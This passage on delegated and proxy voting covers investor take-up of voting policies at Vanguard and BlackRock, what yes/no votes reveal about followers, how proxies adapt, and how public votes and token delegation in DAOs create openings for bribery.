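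Investors with distinctive views seem to look for a policy that matches them. Segal (2026) reports in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* that 78% of those choosing a policy in Vanguard's ESG fund picked the ESG policy, compared with 12% across all funds. Among investors under 30, 39% chose it, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. The ESG policy's overall share has fallen since 2025, but its share within the ESG fund has risen from 73% in 2023, so the overall fall probably reflects the addition of new funds with different investors.

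These figures show that investors' broad outlook affects which policy they choose, but not that they find the policy closest to their views on particular votes. *Do Mutual Funds Represent Individual Investors?* (Zytnick 2024) has better evidence on individual views, because its data include votes people cast on shares they owned directly. Funds' votes were unrelated to those of their own investors, except in small ESG funds that attracted people with strong ideological views. Zytnick suggests that investors notice an investment's obvious ideological features and miss the subtler ones. However, these investors were choosing a fund, and probably considered returns and fees as well as votes.

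Even a careful investor may be unable to predict a voting policy's votes. Brav and colleagues looked at 1,014 director elections in which Glass Lewis's ESG policy disagreed with its standard policy. They could not trace 350 of the ESG policy's votes against directors to its published guidelines.

Few investors choose a voting policy. By July 2026, 507,000 Vanguard investors had chosen one, up from 82,000 a year earlier. They made up about 2% of the roughly 22 million who were eligible (Vanguard 2026) and held $151 billion of about $4 trillion in eligible assets, or just under 4%. Take-up is higher at BlackRock, where Brav and colleagues report a participation rate of 22% by assets ($812 billion of $3.65 trillion). It is also higher among people who invest directly through Vanguard, who had selected policies for 9% of their eligible assets, compared with about 3% for all investors (Vanguard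 2025).

Surveys suggest far more interest than this. In one cited by Almazora (2026) in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, 55% of investors expressed strong interest in such programmes. The number of funds offering a choice rose from about 400 to more than 900 in a year, and Vanguard plans to include all its US equity index funds in 2027. In December 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that advisers may pass votes through to investors, mirror other shareholders' votes or, if their clients agree, not vote at all.

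Mirror voting has almost the same effect as abstaining. If 60% of the other shares support a proposal, adding mirrored votes leaves support at 60%. Mirror voting would suit investors who know nothing about the companies, but they rarely make any choice, so the manager votes for them by default.

The default matters because it affects so many votes. Brav and colleagues examined 132 close votes from 2025 and estimated that 14 would have gone the other way if all investors in Vanguard's equity index funds had chosen a policy. The estimate assumes that the remaining investors would choose as the early participants did, but people who bother to choose probably have stronger views than those who don't.

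### What a yes/no vote reveals

Most decisions in these systems are votes for or against a proposal, which makes it hard to tell which proxy was nearest to a follower. Suppose the union saves at level 5 and votes on raising the level to 7. If preferences are symmetric, everyone above 6 votes yes. A follower at 6.5 then votes the same way as a proxy at 9 and the opposite way to a proxy at 5.5, even though the latter is much nearer. Votes on many levels would narrow down each person's position, but real proposals concern unrelated subjects and seldom fit on one line.

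Votes that pass or fail a proposal also involve no averaging, so the records can't show whether followers would choose a distant proxy to pull an average towards their own position, as many students did when naming numbers in the Milan experiment.

Followers who never vote directly leave no record of their own views, so the Pirate Party's 61% agreement rate describes only people who both voted and delegated. Blockchain records identify accounts rather than people. One person can hold several accounts, so an apparent delegation may be a transfer between them.

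### Whether followers leave and proxies adapt

Miller expected that voters would withdraw their support from representatives who changed their views. LiquidFeedback and most DAOs make this easy. Kling and colleagues think the risk of losing votes helped keep the Pirate Party's proxies responsible, but they did not test whether followers were more likely to leave after a proxy voted against their wishes. The platform's records show when members removed a delegation, so researchers could test this. They could compare followers of the same proxy who had voted differently on an earlier proposal, and see which of them left after the proxy's next vote on a similar one.

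The low participation of DAO proxies suggests that many followers don't watch them closely, because a follower can see that a proxy has missed two votes out of three without knowing anything about the proposals. At Curve, members who have handed their tokens to Convex can't take their votes back directly. They have to sell the substitute tokens Convex gave them on an exchange, often at a large discount.

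There is little sign that proxies misstate their views to gain voting weight. In Bielous and Meir's model, proxies change their positions to attract followers, but the approval rates of the Pirate Party's leading proxies rose only after they had received votes. The 160 members who voted yes every time also received fewer delegations than other users, an average of 1.05 compared with 1.48. This evidence is weak, however, because researchers cannot detect a misstated view without knowing the true one, and a proxy who wanted followers could have adopted popular views from the start.

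Firms that write voting policies are less likely to change them to attract followers, because they receive a fixed fee however many investors choose their policies. Brav and colleagues discuss linking the fee to the number of investors who choose a policy, which would give the firms a reason to design better ones. But like candidates seeking votes, the firms would then also gain by moving their policies towards the views of large groups of investors, whether or not this improved the decisions.

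Hall recommends rewarding DAO proxies who vote often. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) argues that payment can make proxies' work more continuous and professional, but that its effect depends largely on which behaviour it rewards. Paying proxies for each vote they cast encourages participation, but they can earn the payment without reading the proposals. Paying them according to how many followers they have would encourage them to declare whatever position attracts the most followers.

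### Public votes, bribery and pressure

LiquidFeedback publishes every vote under a pseudonym. This lets followers check how their proxies voted, but it means giving up the secret ballot. Without such records, followers would have to trust proxies to vote as they had declared.

The same records help anyone who wants to buy votes. Under a secret ballot, a person can take a bribe and still vote as they like, so the buyer can't be sure the bribe worked. If votes are public, the buyer can check how the person voted before paying. Delegation can also reduce the number of people to bribe. Suppose a proposal is losing by 46 votes to 54. The buyer needs to change five votes, which could mean making secret deals with five people or with a single proxy with a weight of 5.

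DAO proxies may be especially easy to bribe because delegation transfers the votes but not the tokens. Suppose a proxy votes with 100,000 tokens, of which it owns 1,000 and its followers own the rest. If a harmful proposal passed and reduced the value of each token by $1, the proxy would lose $1,000 and the followers would lose $99,000. A selfish proxy who expected no other consequences would accept any bribe above $1,000.

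The threat of withdrawal raises that price if the position is worth keeping. If the proxy expected to earn another $5,000 from it and would certainly lose it after taking the bribe, the buyer would have to offer more than $6,000. Paying proxies can therefore protect against bribery, provided that followers notice the betrayal and leave. But they will usually notice only after the vote has counted, and the threat does little to deter a proxy who is about to step down.

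Buying tokens is another way to buy votes. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote and then emptied the treasury. None of the DAOs that require voters to lock up their tokens had suffered such an attack, since the attacker would be left holding tokens that had lost their value. But the long lock-up periods that deter attackers also encourage members to use companies like Convex, and this concentrates votes again.

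A proxy who depends on tokens delegated by one large holder has good reason to vote as that holder wishes. At Uniswap, Andreessen Horowitz may have chosen affiliates who already agreed with it, or the affiliates may have feared losing its tokens, and their votes would look the same either way. Public delegations can also expose followers to pressure, because an employer or a powerful proxy can see who has withdrawn support.

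A system could publish proxies' votes and keep followers' choices secret. Vanguard comes close to this by listing on its website how many shares each policy directed on each proposal. Under such a system, followers could check their proxies and leave without fear, and nobody could verify that a follower had sold a delegation. Proxies could still be bribed. In a small group, they might also guess who had left, since a proxy who loses one of three followers has only three people to suspect.
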